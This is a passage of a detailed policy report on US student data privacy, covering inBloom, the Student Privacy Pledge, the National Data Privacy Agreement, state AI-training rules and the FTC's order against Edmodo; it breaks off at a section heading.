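Supporters thought inBloom was stricter than ordinary practice. Rob Curtin, an education executive at Microsoft, said it offered more security and control over access than most districts had. Streichenberger said many education technology companies had a vague privacy policy or none at all. FunnyMonkey's *Student Privacy, Data Collection, inBloom, and Having an Informed Conversation*, a post on an education technology blog, described security in many small and mid-size districts as one administrator doing the work of five people. Justice Breslin accepted that the new system could support more security features than the districts' existing systems, but he relied on an affidavit from the state's side.

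Most of this account comes from people with a stake in the project, and none of them compared inBloom's contract with a sample of ordinary ones. Still, it is plausible. In the memo that Slentz attached, Wagner wrote that New York's 693 districts had no standard security rules for vendors and that each had to enforce privacy terms on its own.

Haimson disputed the comparison. She said that the companies running existing dashboards rarely saw personal data, and that when something broke, a district gave them a temporary password to fix it. Carey (2013), speaking for the New York Civil Liberties Union in *Testimony Before the New York State Assembly Committee*, saw merit on both sides. A shared system could replace insecure habits such as sending student records by ordinary email, but it would also let one intruder reach everything and make it easy for an administrator to give a company more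 access than it needed. The state's agreement covered "400 granular data elements" and allowed officials to add more. Carey wanted legislators to set strict rules on deletion and to let families sue over misuse.

The fear that inBloom would sell student data did not come true, but this is weak evidence that the contract worked. inBloom lasted 14 months, never received most New York students' names, and was funded by foundations. It planned to charge $2 to $5 per student from 2015, but it was losing the states that would have paid. Haimson quoted its backers as saying that it was "exploring cost recovery partnerships with select vendors". An organisation can easily keep a promise not to sell data while foundations pay its bills, and a few years of poor revenue would have been a proper test.

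inBloom had no known breach either, so nobody found out whether New York would have enforced the agreement, who would have compensated families, or how soon they would have heard. It is also unclear whether inBloom's promise to delete would have held if the state had not ordered the deletion.

The opponents' main objection was that the state and inBloom had settled the terms without asking parents, and better terms, such as a tighter clause on selling data, would not have answered it. Mark Beehler, chief information officer of the West Seneca schools, told state senators that nobody had sought parents' consent or formally told them that the state was disclosing their children's records. Parents eventually got their say through school boards and the legislature, which were much better placed to end the agreement than to improve it.

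### What replaced inBloom

Between October 2015 and December 2016, Bulger and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had been involved with inBloom, for one to two hours each. They found interviewees through published accounts and suggestions from experts and other interviewees. The group included inBloom's chief executive and product chief, state and district officials, and two parents. Haimson was the only leader of the opposition interviewed. The researchers disclosed that their institute received money from Microsoft and had previously received money from the Gates Foundation, and that McCormick had worked for a company with a $31 million contract to build New York's portal.

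They attributed the collapse mainly to the public's low tolerance for risk and to inBloom's failure to explain its benefits and win people over. People who had built or bought the system would naturally blame poor communication, so the study may understate how many parents understood the plan and still objected to it. Better publicity might not have been enough. Tom Dunn, the state Education Department's spokesman, told the researchers that he had repeatedly asked for examples of what the system would do for a teacher or a parent and never got a sufficient answer.

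The study's other main finding is that companies moved towards closed, proprietary systems, which schools adopted piecemeal. Interviewees mentioned Google Apps for Education, Edmodo and ClassDojo, among others. Clever, a start-up that passes records from schools' systems to apps without storing them, reached 10,000 schools "with no public outcry", according to KQED. The evidence comes from interviews and examples rather than a count of products, and the researchers acknowledged that earlier school software had been fragmented too. inBloom's failure probably did more to preserve this pattern than to create it.

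The older, piecemeal system is harder for parents to oversee. inBloom's critics in New York could focus on one service agreement and one seven-page privacy policy, and journalists in several states read the same documents. Under the piecemeal system, a parent who wants to know what companies may do with a child's records has to find separate terms for each product, and the school may never have negotiated any of them.

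## The Student Privacy Pledge, 2014 to 2025

In October 2014, less than six months after inBloom announced its closure, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, launched the Student Privacy Pledge. Education technology companies could voluntarily respond to the fears inBloom had raised by signing this public list of twelve commitments on student data. Thirteen companies and one non-profit signed at the launch, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism*, and some advocacy groups immediately doubted that self-regulation would work. President Obama endorsed the pledge. Nearly 500 companies had signed by the time the Future of Privacy Forum retired it on April 25, 2025.

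### What signatories promised

The original text, the Future of Privacy Forum's *K-12 School Service Provider Pledge to Safeguard Student Privacy*, took effect on January 1, 2015. These were its main commitments:

| Subject | Promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Not to sell students' personal information | In a merger or acquisition, the new owner could keep the data if it accepted the same commitments |
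| Advertising | Not to use student information to target advertisements at students based on their behaviour | Did not rule out other advertising |
| Profiling | Not to build a personal profile of a student | Allowed for authorised school purposes, or if a parent or student agreed |
| Retention | Not to knowingly keep personal information for longer than school purposes required | Set no deadline; a parent or student could agree to longer |
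| Security | To maintain a comprehensive security program suited to the sensitivity of the data | Did not name specific safeguards such as encryption |
| Subcontractors | To hold vendors that received the data to the same commitments | Applied to vendors that helped deliver the service |
| Policy changes | To give prominent notice and a choice before using data in a way inconsistent with the original terms | Applied to material changes |

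The think tank described the commitments as a concise account of existing federal law and guidance on student data. They went further than FERPA in at least one respect, because they limited how long a vendor could keep records, which FERPA's school-official exception does not do.

A revised pledge took effect on December 1, 2020, and the old one lapsed the following June. Signatories now also promised to give schools and families resources on protecting privacy, and to consider privacy and security when developing products. The revision replaced the pledge's own definition of student information with the one in California's 2014 student privacy statute and expressly excluded de-identified data.

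### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Federal and state consumer protection laws forbid companies to deceive their customers. If a company advertises that it follows the pledge and then breaks it, the FTC or a state attorney general can sue over the false statement, even if no student privacy statute forbids the conduct. Under Texas case law, for example, an act is deceptive if it could mislead "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person", and the state can seek up to $10,000 for each violation.

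A school had no contractual right to enforce the pledge unless it wrote similar terms into its own agreement. Enforcement also depended on someone discovering that a company had broken the pledge. Companies signed without an outside audit. In a 2021 critique for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Ferrari and colleagues wrote that the Future of Privacy Forum had apparently created no system for regularly checking compliance.

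### The complaint about Google

Google signed the pledge in January 2015, after the launch. That December, EFF asked the FTC to investigate the company. According to InformationWeek's *EFF Accuses Google Of Violating Student Privacy*, EFF alleged that Google collected information for its own benefit about students who used its services outside the education package while logged in to their school accounts. EFF also objected that Google sold schools Chromebooks with Chrome Sync switched on, a feature that copied students' browsing data to the company's servers.

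Google replied that it used an individual's synced data only to run features for that person, and used bulk data only after removing information about individual users. The Future of Privacy Forum rejected the complaint on the day EFF made it public. It argued that school administrators controlled Chrome Sync and that the complaint did not concern any data use the pledge restricted. The forum, a think tank, received money from Google, as Doran reported in *Complaint Accuses Google of Breaking Student-Privacy Pledge* (2015).

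The disagreement was mainly about which services the pledge covered. Its definition of a school service provider excluded companies when they acted as providers of general-audience services. EFF thought the pledge should still apply when a student reached such a service through a school login. According to EFF, the trade group that had helped write the pledge disagreed. The trade group's reading fits the wording better, but a parent who saw Google's name on the list would probably not have guessed that the pledge might not apply when a child opened YouTube.

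EFF said Google had agreed to disable one of the sync settings on school Chromebooks. The FTC had taken no action by autumn 2016 and has not announced any since.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Google in federal court in February 2020. The New Mexico Attorney General's *Complaint* (2020) made a similar allegation about Chrome Sync and quoted a letter in which Google told a US senator that it might use data from the additional services to improve and develop products. The state's main claim was under COPPA, but it also sued under a state law against unfair and deceptive practices. In that claim, it listed Google's signing of the pledge among the company's misrepresentations.

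Google argued that COPPA overrode the state claim and that its alleged conduct was not connected to any purchase by students or schools. Google gave schools its education package for free, so a ruling in its favour on the second point could have made it hard to use the New Mexico law against free classroom tools.

The judge never decided either point. The US District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Order on Google's Motion to Dismiss and Motion for Judicial Notice* (2020) dismissed the COPPA claim because FTC guidance allows schools to consent for parents or to collect parents' consent, and then declined to hear the state claims. In December 2021 the parties settled this case along with another about children's game apps. Google paid $5.5 million and agreed to voluntary changes to its education product, but the state could do little more than check whether the company had made them,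 according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *New Mexico Attorney General Settles Google Children's Privacy Cases*.

### The removal of Illuminate and PowerSchool

The Future of Privacy Forum removed Illuminate Education, which made software for tracking grades and attendance, from the pledge in August 2022, after an intruder had gained access to student records. According to *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*, the think tank had repeatedly asked whether the company encrypted all student information, and the company would not say that it did. Failing to encrypt would have broken the pledge's security commitment and, because New York's section 2-d requires encryption, its commitment to obey the law. The think tank referred the matter to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York.

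In 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum removed PowerSchool, whose systems hold student records for thousands of districts, from the pledge after a much larger theft of data. The company appeared not to have required a second proof of identity besides a password on the account the hacker used. PowerSchool did not provide further information within the think tank's standard 30-day review period, according to *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*. This time the think tank announced no referral to regulators.

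Both reviews began after the press reported a breach. A company that kept essays too long, or used them to build a new product, would have been much less likely to attract a review, because neither practice leads to a ransom demand or press coverage.

### Whether a regulator ever relied on the pledge

No regulator appears to have brought a case based only on the pledge, and no court has decided whether breaking it was deceptive. New Mexico came closest, and two later state actions used the pledge as supporting evidence.

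In November 2025, California, Connecticut and New York obtained $5.1 million from Illuminate. The attorneys general said the company had misrepresented its compliance with the pledge after the think tank dropped it as a signatory, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways from California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025). Another law firm's summary, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement*, explains that Illuminate's privacy policy still advertised the company as a signatory. That false statement was far easier to prove than a failure to maintain a "comprehensive" security program. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions the pledge in one paragraph of facts. Its legal claims rest on state privacy statutes and on the company's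 general statements about its security, so California could have brought much the same case if the pledge had never existed.

Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* lists the company's advertising of the pledge among many allegedly misleading claims, most of them specific statements about security. The state's lawyers last viewed the blog post that mentioned the pledge in August 2025, after PowerSchool had been removed from the pledge and four months after the pledge ended.

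The FTC took little action on student privacy. Ferrari counted 66 consumer privacy cases that the agency had reviewed since the start of 2018, none of them mainly about student privacy. The agency later acted against Edmodo, one of the pledge's first signatories, relying mainly on COPPA. The threat of enforcement may still have led some companies to improve their practices before signing, but nobody seems to have measured this.

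### The critics' objections

EFF liked most of the twelve commitments but objected to the pledge's definitions. The 2015 version covered "personally identifiable information" and other data linked to it, but did not define the term. EFF argued in 2016 that companies could therefore collect a student's search history without restriction if they did not attach a name to it. FERPA's definition is wider than that reading because it also covers indirect identifiers.

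The 2020 revision probably dealt with much of this, since California's statute lists search activity, documents and location among its examples. Ferrari was still dissatisfied because the statute does not define personally identifiable information either, an omission the Future of Privacy Forum had itself criticised.

The new exclusion of de-identified data was a more serious problem. The pledge set no standard for de-identification, so a company could replace each student's name with a number and claim that the rest of the record was no longer covered. A regulator might well call that claim deceptive, but would first have to argue about what "de-identified" meant.

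Ferrari also found the range of covered services confusing. The 2015 version applied to services "both designed and marketed" for schools. One sentence of the revision required only that a service be marketed for schools, but the next excluded general-audience services "not designed and marketed for schools." A company could join if just one of its products qualified, and the pledge did not apply to its other products. It also did not cover colleges. Under these rules, the pledge would have covered a classroom tutoring app, but probably not a consumer chatbot that a teacher asked the class to use.

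Several commitments also exempted uses that a school, parent or student had authorised. Ferrari pointed out that a school could give permission on behalf of families that objected, and that parents might agree because of a confusing default setting or because the class had no alternative.

The Future of Privacy Forum defended the pledge, arguing that it was never meant to be a complete privacy policy or a substitute for better laws. It set a minimum that companies could not quietly abandon, and California's statute, which many other states copied, contains similar commitments. The Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements* adds that most signatories joined because they wanted to be conscientious about privacy. That may be true, but districts could not distinguish those companies from others that joined to use the logo.

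### Product improvement and AI training

Neither version of the pledge mentions AI or model training. Whether signatories could train models on identifiable student data depends on the meaning of "educational/school purposes", for which the pledge let them use such data. The definition covers work that usually takes place at a school's direction, that the school would otherwise give to its own employees, and that helps to run or improve school activities. Its examples include the "development and improvement of products/services intended for educational/school use".

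A vendor could argue that this example allowed it to fine-tune an essay-marking model on named students' work and sell the model to other schools. A stricter reading would require the example to meet the rest of the definition too, including the test that school employees would otherwise do the work. The same dispute arises under FERPA's school-official exception, where the U.S. Department of Education's 2014 guidance favours the stricter reading. Signatories had also promised to obey the law and to use data only for purposes that a school, teacher, parent or student had authorised.

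The pledge barred companies from training a general-purpose chatbot on identifiable essays without a parent's or student's authorisation, because such a product is not intended for schools, but it let them train any model on de-identified essays. The retention commitment was similarly weak, because if product development counted as a school purpose, a company could say it still needed the essays for as long as development continued.

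Two other commitments gave schools more protection. A vendor that sent essays to an AI company had to hold that company to the same commitments, a requirement that FERPA's rules do not spell out for subprocessors. A vendor that had promised not to train on student data had to give prominent notice and a choice before it could change its policy and start using essays it already held.

### Why the pledge ended, and what remains of it

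In *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum explained why it ended the pledge. More than 40 states had passed student privacy laws since 2014. These laws apply to education technology companies whether or not they signed the pledge, and many go further than the pledge or require a district to sign a data agreement. According to *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025), John Verdi, the organisation's senior vice president for policy, also said that the pledge was not written to address the problems of AI and that it made more sense to build rules for AI from the ground up. GoGuardian said it would keep to the same standards and remove references to the pledge from its website.

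The argument about state laws is sound for the sale of student data, targeted advertising and security, where statutes with penalties restrict vendors more effectively than the pledge did. It is weaker for AI, because the pledge ended in 2025 and no new public commitment replaced it. The think tank recommended a standard data agreement for districts and vendors and a voluntary cybersecurity pledge run by a federal agency.

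It also told signatories that they "remain legally bound" by the pledge for data they collected while they were members. An earlier FTC case gives this some support. In 2004 the agency settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. A school that gave records to a signatory in 2023 could make a similar argument if the company now used them to train a general AI model.

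No court appears to have tested the argument for the pledge, and the evidence is becoming harder to find. The think tank promised to keep its public list of signatories only until July 31, 2025, and asked companies to delete their own references to the pledge. A parent would now have to show when the company was a member, which version it had accepted, and that it collected the child's records during that period.

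## The standard data privacy agreement between districts and vendors

When the Future of Privacy Forum ended its pledge, it recommended that districts and vendors use a standard data agreement. The main American template is the National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA), which a district and a vendor sign alongside their purchase contract. Its publisher, the Student Data Privacy Consortium, is part of the Access 4 Learning Community, a non-profit whose members include districts, state agencies and software companies. Thirteen states already had similar agreements when members began work on a national one, according to the non-profit's guide to the template, *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025).

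The Student Data Privacy Consortium reports that districts and vendors have signed or joined more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016, and that districts in 40 states take part. That is an average of about 17 agreements for each of the country's roughly 13,000 districts. The total includes districts that adopted another district's terms, so it shows how far the template has spread but not how many districts negotiated terms.

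The current version of the agreement, 2.2, dates from November 2025, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*, an online reference on education law. The lawyer Mark Williams wrote the agreement's text, the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, with members of the consortium.

### Ownership and permitted purpose

Clause 2.1 gives the district, not the vendor, ownership of all student data, including copies and intellectual property rights. It does not settle whether an essay belongs to the district or to the child who wrote it, and it gives parents no rights against the vendor. If a parent asks the vendor to correct or delete something, the vendor must refer the parent to the district.

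The agreement defines student data to include information that the vendor collects, creates or infers, so a reading app's prediction that a child is dyslexic has the same protection as the child's name.

The standard text has no clause on AI or model training. Whether a vendor may train on identifiable student essays therefore depends mainly on clause 4.2, which lets it use student data "for no purpose other than performing the Services outlined in Exhibit 'A'", or as the district instructs. Exhibit A lists the products the agreement covers. A company that trains a general model for other customers is not performing a service for the district, and clause 4.7 also bars commercial uses other than providing the service.

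The vendor's best argument would come from the wording of Exhibit A. If the exhibit describes "a writing tutor that learns from student work", the vendor could argue that training is part of the service. Clause 4.7 also permits adaptive and customised learning, which a vendor could cite if it fine-tuned a model for the district's own students.

Vendors can also add products to Exhibit A if they replace old ones or offer new capabilities. The vendor must notify the district, which has 30 days to object in writing. If the district does not reply, the addition becomes part of the agreement. A company that sells reading software could add an AI tutor this way. Each new product widens the purposes for which the company may use the data, though the company could not rewrite clause 4.2.

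### De-identified data and product improvement

Vendors have far more freedom with de-identified data. Under clause 4.5, they may use it for "research, development, and improvement" of their educational products, and for any purpose the law allows. A vendor could de-identify a district's essays and, without asking the district, use them to train a commercial grading model or even a general chatbot. Vendors keep this right after the contract ends and after any request to delete student data.

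The clause requires the vendor to follow federal standards or guidance on de-identification and prohibits it from trying to re-identify students. Without the district's permission, the vendor may share the data only with subprocessors, so it could not sell a collection of de-identified essays to an AI company. It could probably sell a model it had trained on those essays, because the clause covers the data and does not mention models. The vendor also decides for itself whether its de-identification meets the standard, and the national text does not require it to show the district its method.

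### Subprocessors

A vendor must have an agreement with every subprocessor. The agreement must protect student data at least as strictly as the NDPA does and ban the sale of the data. If an essay tool sends students' work to an AI company, the AI company should be allowed to use that work only for the same purposes as the tool's maker.

The definitions weaken this rule because a subprocessor agreement can be a set of terms that the vendor accepted by clicking, and an AI company's standard terms may not match the NDPA. If they don't, the vendor would be in breach, but the district would have trouble finding out because the standard text does not require the vendor to name its subprocessors. An AI company that changes its terms has to notify the vendor, but nobody has to notify the district.

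### Audits and breach notices

Clause 5.2 requires the vendor to conduct a security audit or assessment at least once a year and after any data breach. A district can get a redacted copy of the report if it gives ten days' notice and signs a confidentiality agreement, but it cannot send its own auditor. California's older version of the agreement, which the Student Data Privacy Consortium hosts, is much stronger because it gives the district reasonable access to the vendor's facilities, staff and records, and treats a refusal to cooperate as a material breach.

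A security audit also covers only part of what a district needs to know. It tests whether outsiders can get into the system, so an auditor could approve a company's encryption and passwords without checking whether its engineers had copied student essays into a training set.

The vendor must notify the district within 72 hours of confirming a data breach, unless that would disrupt a police investigation. The district must then tell families. The agreement defines a breach as unauthorised access to student data, or its unauthorised release, disclosure or acquisition, so a vendor that misuses data it already holds probably does not have to tell anyone. A Colorado agreement published by Wilson Language Training (2026), a company that sells reading programs, requires notice within 72 hours of discovering that a subprocessor has misused student data, but does not require notice of the vendor's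 own misuse.

A district whose vendor breaks the agreement can end both the NDPA and the purchase contract, and can sue in its local courts. The NDPA sets no penalty or compensation, which leaves damages to the purchase contract and state law. It mentions costs in only one situation, where the vendor may ask the district to pay for a breach the district caused.

### Deletion at the end of the contract

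Clause 4.6 gives a vendor 60 days to delete student data after the district asks in writing or the NDPA terminates. While the agreement is active, the vendor follows its own retention schedule, which it must show the district on request. The district can also use a form, Exhibit D, to order the vendor to delete particular records, such as those of a graduating class or a single child. An official at the company signs the form to confirm the deletion, and no outsider verifies it.

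Many subscriptions lapse. If the purchase contract runs out and nobody terminates the privacy agreement, the 60-day deletion deadline does not start automatically. The vendor then deletes the data when the district tells it to, when the law requires, or on the vendor's own schedule. A district that has stopped using a product is unlikely to remember to send the form requesting deletion. The vendor's other duties continue, because the NDPA stays in force as long as the vendor holds the data.

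The deletion clause does not mention backups. Logs that identify a student count as student data, so the vendor has to delete them too. De-identified data is exempt.

### How other districts adopt the same terms

Exhibit E, the "General Offer of Privacy Terms", lets other districts adopt the privacy terms a vendor has agreed to with one district. Once the vendor signs it, any other district covered by the offer, normally one in the same state, can sign and receive the same protections, though it still has to agree on price and services with the vendor. In California's version, the vendor can withdraw the offer if the law or its products change materially, or after three years. Vendors that sign the unmodified national text must also sign Exhibit E.

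The standard agreement saves a lot of work. The Access 4 Learning Community points out that vendors used to have separate contracts with thousands of districts, many of which had no lawyers to negotiate them. A rural district can now get terms that a large district's lawyers have already reviewed.

But the same system discourages districts from asking for more. All negotiated changes go into Exhibit H. If the state's alliance of districts approves a change, or lets districts approve changes themselves, the vendor can choose to offer the new terms to others. If the alliance does neither, the document becomes a "District-Modified" agreement, which no other district can join, so the vendor must sign with each district individually. A district that negotiates a ban on AI training may therefore get it only for itself. Alliances can add state terms for everyone in Exhibit G, but the guide limits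 these to what specific laws or regulations require.

### AI addenda

California's version 1.5 includes an AI addendum, with a 2024 copyright notice from California IT in Education, an association of school technology staff. Two sections of the addendum conflict on whether a district can consent to AI training. One prohibits a vendor from using student data for AI training "without prior written consent from the District", while the other states that student data "shall not be used for training purposes", with no exception for consent. If a district gave consent, the vendor could cite the first section, and a parent who objected could cite the second.

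The addendum also has a schedule on which the vendor ticks the kinds of data its AI collects. One box is for "Input Data", which the schedule describes as information used to train, validate and test a model, so a vendor could truthfully tick it even though the same form forbids training. The ban does not cover de-identified data, because the agreement's definition of student data excludes it.

Other parts of the addendum are more useful. The vendor must notify the district when it adds AI functions to a product, provide a summary of its bias audits on request, and monitor how often its AI produces false answers.

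Under the Colorado agreement, the provider "shall not use Student Data to train Artificial Intelligence (AI) models". The agreement also deletes older wording that let the purchase contract add permitted uses, as does version 2.2 of the national text. Some districts have written their own forms. Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* requires vendors to describe which AI models they use, where the training data came from and how they improve the model.

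### What state law adds

A state law binds a company even if the district negotiated nothing. New York's Education Law 2-d forbids commercial use of identifiable student data, and the state's regulations count developing or improving products for students as such a use. A vendor that trained a commercial grading model on identifiable student essays would therefore appear to break the law, though the rule does not mention AI.

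California's 2014 statute applied only to services used primarily for school purposes and both designed and marketed for them. Assembly Bill 1159 removes the word "primarily" and covers services either designed or marketed for schools. A company that markets a general chatbot to teachers could therefore fall within the law. The bill also covers any entity working on an operator's behalf, which should include an AI company that supplies a vendor's model. The bill should take effect in January 2027 on the state's usual timetable, except for its college provisions, which start on July 1, 2027.

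Two points favour reading the bill as forbidding the fine-tuning of a grading model, rather than permitting it as improvement of the service. An early draft allowed training that furthered a school purpose and benefited the school, but lawmakers deleted that exception, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database, which tracks California legislation. The bill also takes its definition of generative AI from an existing section of the Civil Code, cited in the California Legislature's analysis, that defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning.

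AB 1159 also changes what the NDPA means in California. Clause 4.5 lets vendors use de-identified data for purposes the law allows, and the test for calling data de-identified is now demanding. The data must not be linkable to a student, school or household, and the company must publicly commit not to re-identify it. Districts that signed the agreement years ago should get these protections without renegotiating, but the right to review a vendor's de-identification method will help only districts with someone able to judge it.

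Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill. Experts cited in The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026) doubted that it would be enough, because companies might still find ways to sell students' data.

MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation, counted 134 bills on AI in education across 31 states this year, though most cover more than data. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3735* would ban AI training on student information unless the training served school purposes or improved the company's own service. That exception would allow much of the training that worries parents. The bill would also generally stop companies from keeping the training data indefinitely, which California's training ban does not address.

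*Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model state law from the education policy group ExcelinEd, would bar training AI on identifiable data and allow training on de-identified data with the district's approval. Alabama has instead used procurement, publishing a model policy that recommends a "data usage restriction" clause in district contracts, according to ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026).

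### District contracts in 2013

Before the consortium existed, a group at Fordham University's law school asked a national sample of large, medium and small districts for their contracts with online service providers, using state public records laws. Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools*, then compared the documents with a checklist of legal duties and privacy norms. These were their main findings:

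| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Districts that relied on cloud services | 95% |
| Districts that told parents about them | 25% |
| Districts with no policy on staff use of online services | 20% |
| Agreements that specified why the district was disclosing student data | Fewer than 25% |
| Agreements that restricted the sale or marketing of student data | Fewer than 7% |

Many agreements also let vendors change the terms without notice, and some let them keep student data forever. The researchers did not check what vendors did with the data, and FERPA also limited vendors, so the last figure does not mean that 93 percent of them sold the data or were free to. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to schools and so had an interest in the subject, paid for the study with a gift, but the method was transparent and the documents came from the districts.

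Reidenberg and colleagues recommended a list of contract terms, along with model clauses and a library of agreements that districts could share. The NDPA and the consortium's registry now provide most of this. Version 2.2 specifies the purpose, lists the types of data, bans sale and sets a deadline for breach notices. It falls short on two recommendations. The researchers wanted districts to have a right to inspect vendors, but the agreement offers only a copy of the vendor's audit report. They also wanted a ban on changes made by one side, but the agreement lets the vendor add products if the district does not respond.

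### What school apps send to other companies

Contracts have clearly improved since 2013, at least for districts that use the template, but it is harder to tell whether software has improved. In 2022 Internet Safety Labs, a non-profit that tests apps, examined more than 1,700 apps that American schools recommended or required. It found that 96 percent shared children's personal information with third parties, often advertising or data-monetisation companies. Human Rights Watch published a similar investigation that year of 164 products that 49 governments had endorsed for online learning during the pandemic. It judged that 89 percent put children's rights at risk or infringed them.

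These percentages don't measure how often vendors broke their contracts, because neither group compared the apps' behaviour with the agreements that districts had signed. The NDPA lets a vendor send student data to companies that host it or analyse faults, and many third parties in the first study may have been such companies. Human Rights Watch also used a broader standard than any American contract, since it measured products against children's rights and included practices that only created a risk.

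Sending data to advertising companies is harder to explain. The NDPA forbids vendors from using student data for targeted advertising, or disclosing it to anyone who is not a subprocessor or otherwise authorised. It allows contextual advertisements, which depend on the page a student is viewing, not the student's history, but an app showing only these would still have to avoid sending the advertising company information that identified the child. If the apps in the American study were under agreements like the NDPA, a fair number of vendors were probably breaking them.

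This kind of testing also lets researchers record which companies an app's traffic reaches, but not what happens to the data on the vendor's own servers. This limit matters for AI. If a classroom chatbot's servers pass an essay to an AI company, or the vendor's engineers add it to a training set, the test will not detect it.

### Click-through terms and the people who review them

When a district signs the NDPA, the agreement's terms on student data override the vendor's terms of service and privacy policy. Later changes to the agreement need both sides' written consent, except for additions that vendors can make by notice. A teacher who clicks "I accept" on an updated policy should therefore not weaken the district's protection. The NDPA doesn't cover an app that a teacher adopts alone, because the vendor's standard terms are then the only agreement.

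Districts try to catch these apps before teachers use them. MOREnet, a network that supports Missouri schools, gives them a checklist for vetting software. MOREnet highly recommends an NDPA if a student must create an account and click to accept terms, or if the app collects identifiable data or scores students' work. For AI tools, the checklist covers whether the system is "open" or "closed", and MOREnet warns that an open one may require parents' consent. The approach is sensible, but it works only if teachers ask before they use an app.

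*Privacy shouldn't depend on district size or zip code*, an article by WSIPC, a cooperative that serves school districts, says large districts often had legal and security teams to do the vetting, while small ones had a handful of staff and sometimes a single person. As a result, CPO Magazine reported in February 2026, reviews fell behind, knowledge was lost when staff left, and privacy rules often existed mainly on paper. Both articles promote the consortium's agreements as the solution, which is a reason to stress how bad things were without them. Their account is still consistent with the Fordham findings on missing documents.

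Shared agreements mainly reduce the work of negotiation. The consortium estimates that they have saved districts and vendors $111 million, but it assumed, without measuring, that each agreement saved each side one hour of legal work at $250. After signing, the district still has to read audit reports, ask about subprocessors, check notices of new products and remember to order the deletion of student data.

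An employee who is responsible for 300 vendors and spends two hours a year on each will spend 600 hours, or 15 full working weeks, not counting time spent on breaches. A vendor's notice about a new AI feature might arrive in the first week of the school year, and if the employee still hasn't read it 30 days later, the feature becomes part of the contract.

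## Edmodo and AllHere: promises by companies that closed

A vendor can delete data, answer an audit or report a breach only while it has staff to do the work. Edmodo, a classroom platform, closed its US service in 2022 while the FTC was investigating it. AllHere, which built a chatbot for the Los Angeles schools, ran out of money in June 2024, three months after the chatbot launched. The FTC took action against Edmodo over its use of children's data, but the criminal charges over AllHere allege fraud against its investors.

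### How Edmodo passed its duties to teachers

Edmodo gave teachers online classrooms where they could hold discussions, set quizzes and exchange private messages with students and parents. Any teacher could open a free account, and districts could subscribe to a paid version. Students registered with a name and email address, and the company sometimes asked for a date of birth and phone number too. Edmodo used identifiers from students' devices to show them advertisements on the free version. Some account holders were in kindergarten. The company estimated that about 600,000 of its users in 2020 were under 13, according to the FTC's business guidance on the case.

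For children under 13, the FTC lets a school give the consent COPPA requires in the parents' place, on two conditions. The company must tell the school what data it collects and how it uses it, and it must use the data only for an educational purpose. The FTC alleged that Edmodo met neither condition. The agency said Edmodo used the data for advertising, which is not an educational purpose, so only parents could have consented to it. It also said teachers who signed up for the free version got little more than a link to the terms of service and privacy policy, which they did not have to open.

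Anyone who opened Edmodo's terms had to scroll to the bottom of the second page to learn who was "solely responsible for complying with COPPA": schools and teachers. They had to get written consent from every parent in advance, keep the forms and hand them over if Edmodo asked. The paragraph mentioned a sample permission slip but did not link to one. A teacher with a class of 25 therefore guaranteed 25 signed forms by clicking a button, probably without knowing it.

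According to the FTC's announcement of the case, Edmodo also kept children's information indefinitely until at least 2020, when it adopted a policy of deleting the information after two years. COPPA already prohibited companies from keeping such data longer than they reasonably needed it.

The Justice Department filed the complaint for the FTC in May 2023. Besides the COPPA violations, it alleged that Edmodo had acted unfairly by making schools carry out the company's legal duties with confusing and inaccurate instructions. The FTC had never before accused a company of an unfair practice in its dealings with schools. Under this theory, a vendor that writes "the teacher is responsible for consent" in its click-through terms may be violating the law by doing so. Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on the theory.

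### The order against Edmodo

The settlement became an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on June 27, 2023. The order, *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), sets a civil penalty of $6 million but suspends all of it because the company could not pay. The full amount becomes due if the court finds that Edmodo hid assets or misstated their value.

The FTC told other education companies to study the conditions it placed on Edmodo's conduct. Edmodo may rely on a school's authorisation only under a written agreement, which FERPA does not require. The agreement must limit the data to educational purposes and describe everything Edmodo collects. A school employee must also give their name and title and confirm that they have the authority to sign.

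The agreement must also put the data under the school's direct control, which the order, unlike the FERPA regulations, defines. A school has direct control if it has a means to:

- review the personal information collected from a child;
- prevent further use of it, or further collection from that child;
- direct the company to delete it.

This definition is narrower than the term's meaning under FERPA, which implies the power to give binding instructions. A school with these three powers can stop a use it knows about, but it has no right to inspect the company's systems for others. The definition is easier to test, though, because an administrator can ask a vendor to show how a school would review one child's records. It binds only Edmodo, but a vendor that falls short of it would have trouble persuading the FTC that a school was in control.

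The order does not settle the dispute over product improvement either. Its definition of "educational purpose" excludes any commercial purpose unrelated to the service the school requested, such as advertising and user profiles, so a company could still argue that fine-tuning is related to the service.

Edmodo must publish a retention schedule that explains why it needs children's data and when it will delete it. It must delete the data within one year after its agreement with a school ends, unless the school asks for a different period. For data outside a school's direct control, the year starts when the data is created. The National Data Privacy Agreement sets a much shorter limit of 60 days, but a district has to enforce that limit itself, whereas the government can take Edmodo back to court.

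### Destroying the models

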